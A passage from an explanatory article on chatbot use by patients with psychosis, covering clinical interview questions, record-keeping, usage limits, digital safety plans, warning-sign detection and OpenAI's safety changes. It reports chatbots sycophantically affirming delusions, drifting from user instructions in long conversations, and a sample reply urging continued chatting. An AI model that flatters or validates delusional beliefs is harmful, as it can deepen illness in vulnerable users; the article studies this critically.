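None of the three lists includes a question about whether the symptoms or the chatbot use began first. Without knowing that, nobody can tell whether the chatbot helped bring on the symptoms or worsened ones that already existed. A clinician could ask, for example, "Had you noticed anything strange before you started talking to it about this?"

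These questions are still untested. Hudon and colleagues based their framework on published research, did not try it on patients, and say it has not been formally validated. Torous's list came from discussions among a small group of clinicians. Researchers still need to find out whether patients answer the questions accurately and whether asking the questions improves care.

### What to write down

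Hudon and colleagues point out that a note saying "uses ChatGPT" is of little clinical use. Their model note includes the hours of use, the purpose, and any effect on beliefs, treatment and daily life. A similar note about the imaginary woman might read:

> *This note is invented.* She first suspected her employer in January and began using ChatGPT in March. She now uses it for two to three hours most nights. She says it agreed that a grey car was suspicious, and she says she has been surer since. Her sister disagrees with her. She has not changed her medication. She showed me part of the conversation.

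A Vanderbilt rater could classify this case as an amplifier with some confidence, but the note wouldn't prove that she would have been less sure without ChatGPT.

Answers from patients who say they don't use chatbots may be the most valuable to researchers. The main weakness of the Vanderbilt study is that a record without the word "chatbot" may mean only that nobody asked. If clinicians asked every patient about chatbot use and recorded every answer, researchers could count the users who came to no harm as well as those who got worse.

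Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 patients with psychosis about chatbot use, 400 of them in a first episode. Clinicians judge that a chatbot worsened the illness of 12 of these 400 patients (3%) and 3 of the other 600 (0.5%), a sixfold difference. But if only 200 of the first-episode patients and 150 of the others use chatbots, the rates among users are 6% and 2%, a threefold difference. The rest of the gap arises because half of the first-episode patients use chatbots, compared with a quarter of the others.

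Hudon and colleagues would let the depth of an interview about AI depend on the patient's problems and the time available, rather than give every patient the full version. That makes sense in a busy clinic, but if doctors ask only when they suspect chatbot use, the records will remain biased. A compromise would be to ask every patient the first two questions in the table and save the rest for those who use a chatbot.

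A hospital that starts routinely asking patients about chatbot use should record the start date, because asking more often would by itself raise the number of recorded cases. Patients may still not answer candidly, and someone who already feels watched may react badly to a request to see their chatbot conversation.

### Limits on use and written instructions

Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend structured limits on chatbot use when a chatbot seems to be making someone worse, along with better sleep, less substance use and more contact with people. They also recommend teaching families to recognise early warning signs, such as social withdrawal. A guide for patients from the American Psychological Association, summarised in epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), advises them to limit their use and verify what a chatbot tells them.

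Some psychiatrists favor stricter measures for certain patients. Taylor, in the University of Michigan Medical School article, says avoiding chatbots is especially important for people who have a clear history of suicidal thinking or are already withdrawing into online life. Shah and Morrin suggest discussing with some patients a plan to restrict access during acute psychosis.

Little evidence supports such limits. The 19-year-old who called his chatbot Noah improved after his team helped him use it less, but the team had also switched him to monthly injections. Olisaeloka and colleagues call for future research to test prevention strategies.

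Other researchers assume that patients will go on using chatbots and try to make that safer. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, propose that patients and clinicians write a "digital safety plan" together. As Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, explains, the plan could include instructions for the chatbot that list the themes of the patient's past delusions and the early signs of a relapse. The patient would give the chatbot permission to step in gently if these reappeared, and could write a message to their future self for it to display. The imaginary woman, once she had recovered, might write:

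> *This instruction is invented.* If I write about being followed, or about cars outside my flat, don't help me work out who it is. Remind me that I felt like this last autumn and that it passed with treatment. Suggest that I call my sister or the clinic.

This has an advantage over a general safeguard, because a question about a parked car means something different when it comes from her than from most people. She would also be hearing her own advice, which she might accept more easily than a doctor's.

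But she could delete the instruction or open a different chatbot, and her next delusion might not involve cars. The chatbot might also gradually stop following the instruction, since in tests some models' replies got worse as the conversation grew longer. She would also have to give a technology company part of her psychiatric history.

Morrin and colleagues based the proposal on a review of about 15 published cases and did not test it on patients. Researchers could first test it without patients by adding such instructions to old conversations and checking whether the replies improve. If they do, a trial could compare relapses among recovered patients with and without a plan.

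### Looking for warning signs in conversations

A chatbot company could also look for warning signs without waiting for the user to write a plan. López González describes a chat-log study by researchers in San Francisco and at Stanford, who hope to find markers of an acute crisis that developers could use in their safeguards. Dohnány and colleagues want systems that detect when a belief is growing stronger over a conversation, because existing filters mostly catch obvious dangers such as explicit talk of suicide.

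OpenAI has built something similar for other emergencies. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that record warning signs from one conversation for use in later ones, for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

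The summaries do not cover delusions, though a delusion can develop over weeks of separate chats that do not look alarming individually. OpenAI says it may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, but does not mention psychosis.

Any such detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week (OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%). A detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so about 6% of its alerts would be right. That error rate might be acceptable if the chatbot suggested a break, but not if it contacted someone's family each time.

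OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults choose a person to notify when they may need support. OpenAI has since introduced it as Trusted Contact. It could help someone who sets it up while well, but a person who comes to believe that their sister is part of a plot may no longer want her as the contact. OpenAI's announcements do not report any trial of Trusted Contact in patients with psychosis.

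### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's main update on delusions came in October 2025. Over 170 mental health clinicians contributed to the company's research, and it trained ChatGPT's default model to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs and to guide people towards real-world help. It also began sending sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI reported three results for conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms:

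| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real ChatGPT use | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines |
| Clinicians' ratings of replies in difficult conversations (n = 677) | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated scoring of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 92% of replies met the guidelines, up from 27% |

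OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the test behind the last result around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally. The older model was therefore bound to score badly. The clinicians' ratings are more convincing, and they show a smaller gain. The new model still gave 61 undesired replies for every 100 from GPT-4o.

The clinicians did not always agree on what a good reply was. Their agreement across all the mental health topics they rated was 71% to 77%, compared with the 50% expected from two people tossing coins. OpenAI's sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts shows why. The reply includes a firm statement that this is impossible, calming exercises and a suggestion to talk to a professional or a friend. Some psychiatrists would avoid contradicting the belief so directly. The reply also includes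 the line "Let's keep talking", which is questionable advice for someone who may need to spend less time with a chatbot.

All these figures describe replies, not users' health. Taylor welcomed the company's changes but worried that they were not enough.

Others want outside checks on the companies. Moore and colleagues mention that US states have demanded safeguards against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". Dohnány and colleagues, three of whom work for Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind, propose a central platform where users, teachers and therapists could report harm, modelled on Britain's "yellow card" scheme for the side effects of medicines. Such reports could reveal new kinds of harm early, but they would not show how common those harms are.

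### User education or safer products

In their report on Ms A, Pierre and colleagues identified two possible risk factors in how people use chatbots: "immersion", or talking to a chatbot at the expense of human company, and "deification", or treating it as a superhuman intelligence or a god. They suggested studying whether sleep, "digital detoxes" and better AI literacy could prevent psychosis. In support, they cited research in which people who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical.

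A psychiatrist at Columbia University objected in a 2026 letter to the same journal. He argued that companies encourage users to deify chatbots, both through the products' design and through marketing that promises expert-level or even superhuman intelligence, so users who believe it are not simply making a mistake. He said that stressing education without acknowledging the companies' role shifts responsibility from developers to their customers. He compared this with how the gambling industry steered research and policy towards problem gamblers and away from its own practices.

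His best evidence was Ms A, who became delusional even though she understood how language models work. Her case shows that technical knowledge is not enough to protect everyone, but education could still help. She was badly short of sleep and, despite her experience with language models, had never worked with chatbots. A lesson on how chatbots flatter people might have helped her more than knowing how they predict words.

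Pierre conceded much of this in his published reply, agreeing that prevention needs safer products as well as better-informed users. He had already called for both regulation and safer products in his original report. He compared chatbots with tobacco and guns, and thought both makers and consumers should bear responsibility. But he doubted that companies would act on their own. Users had complained when GPT-5 became less sycophantic, which suggested to him that sycophancy makes chatbots popular even though it endangers a few people.

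The two psychiatrists therefore disagree mostly about emphasis. The case for putting the companies first is that a change to ChatGPT reaches all its users at once, including people who have never seen a psychiatrist and those too ill to remember a lesson. A clinic can offer education without a company's cooperation, and the lessons still apply if the patient switches to a more agreeable chatbot.

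Neither side cited a trial showing that its preferred remedy prevents psychosis. Education would be easier for a hospital to test. The hospital could randomly choose half of its patients recovering from a first episode, teach them how chatbots come to agree with people, and then compare the two groups' chatbot use and relapses over the following year.
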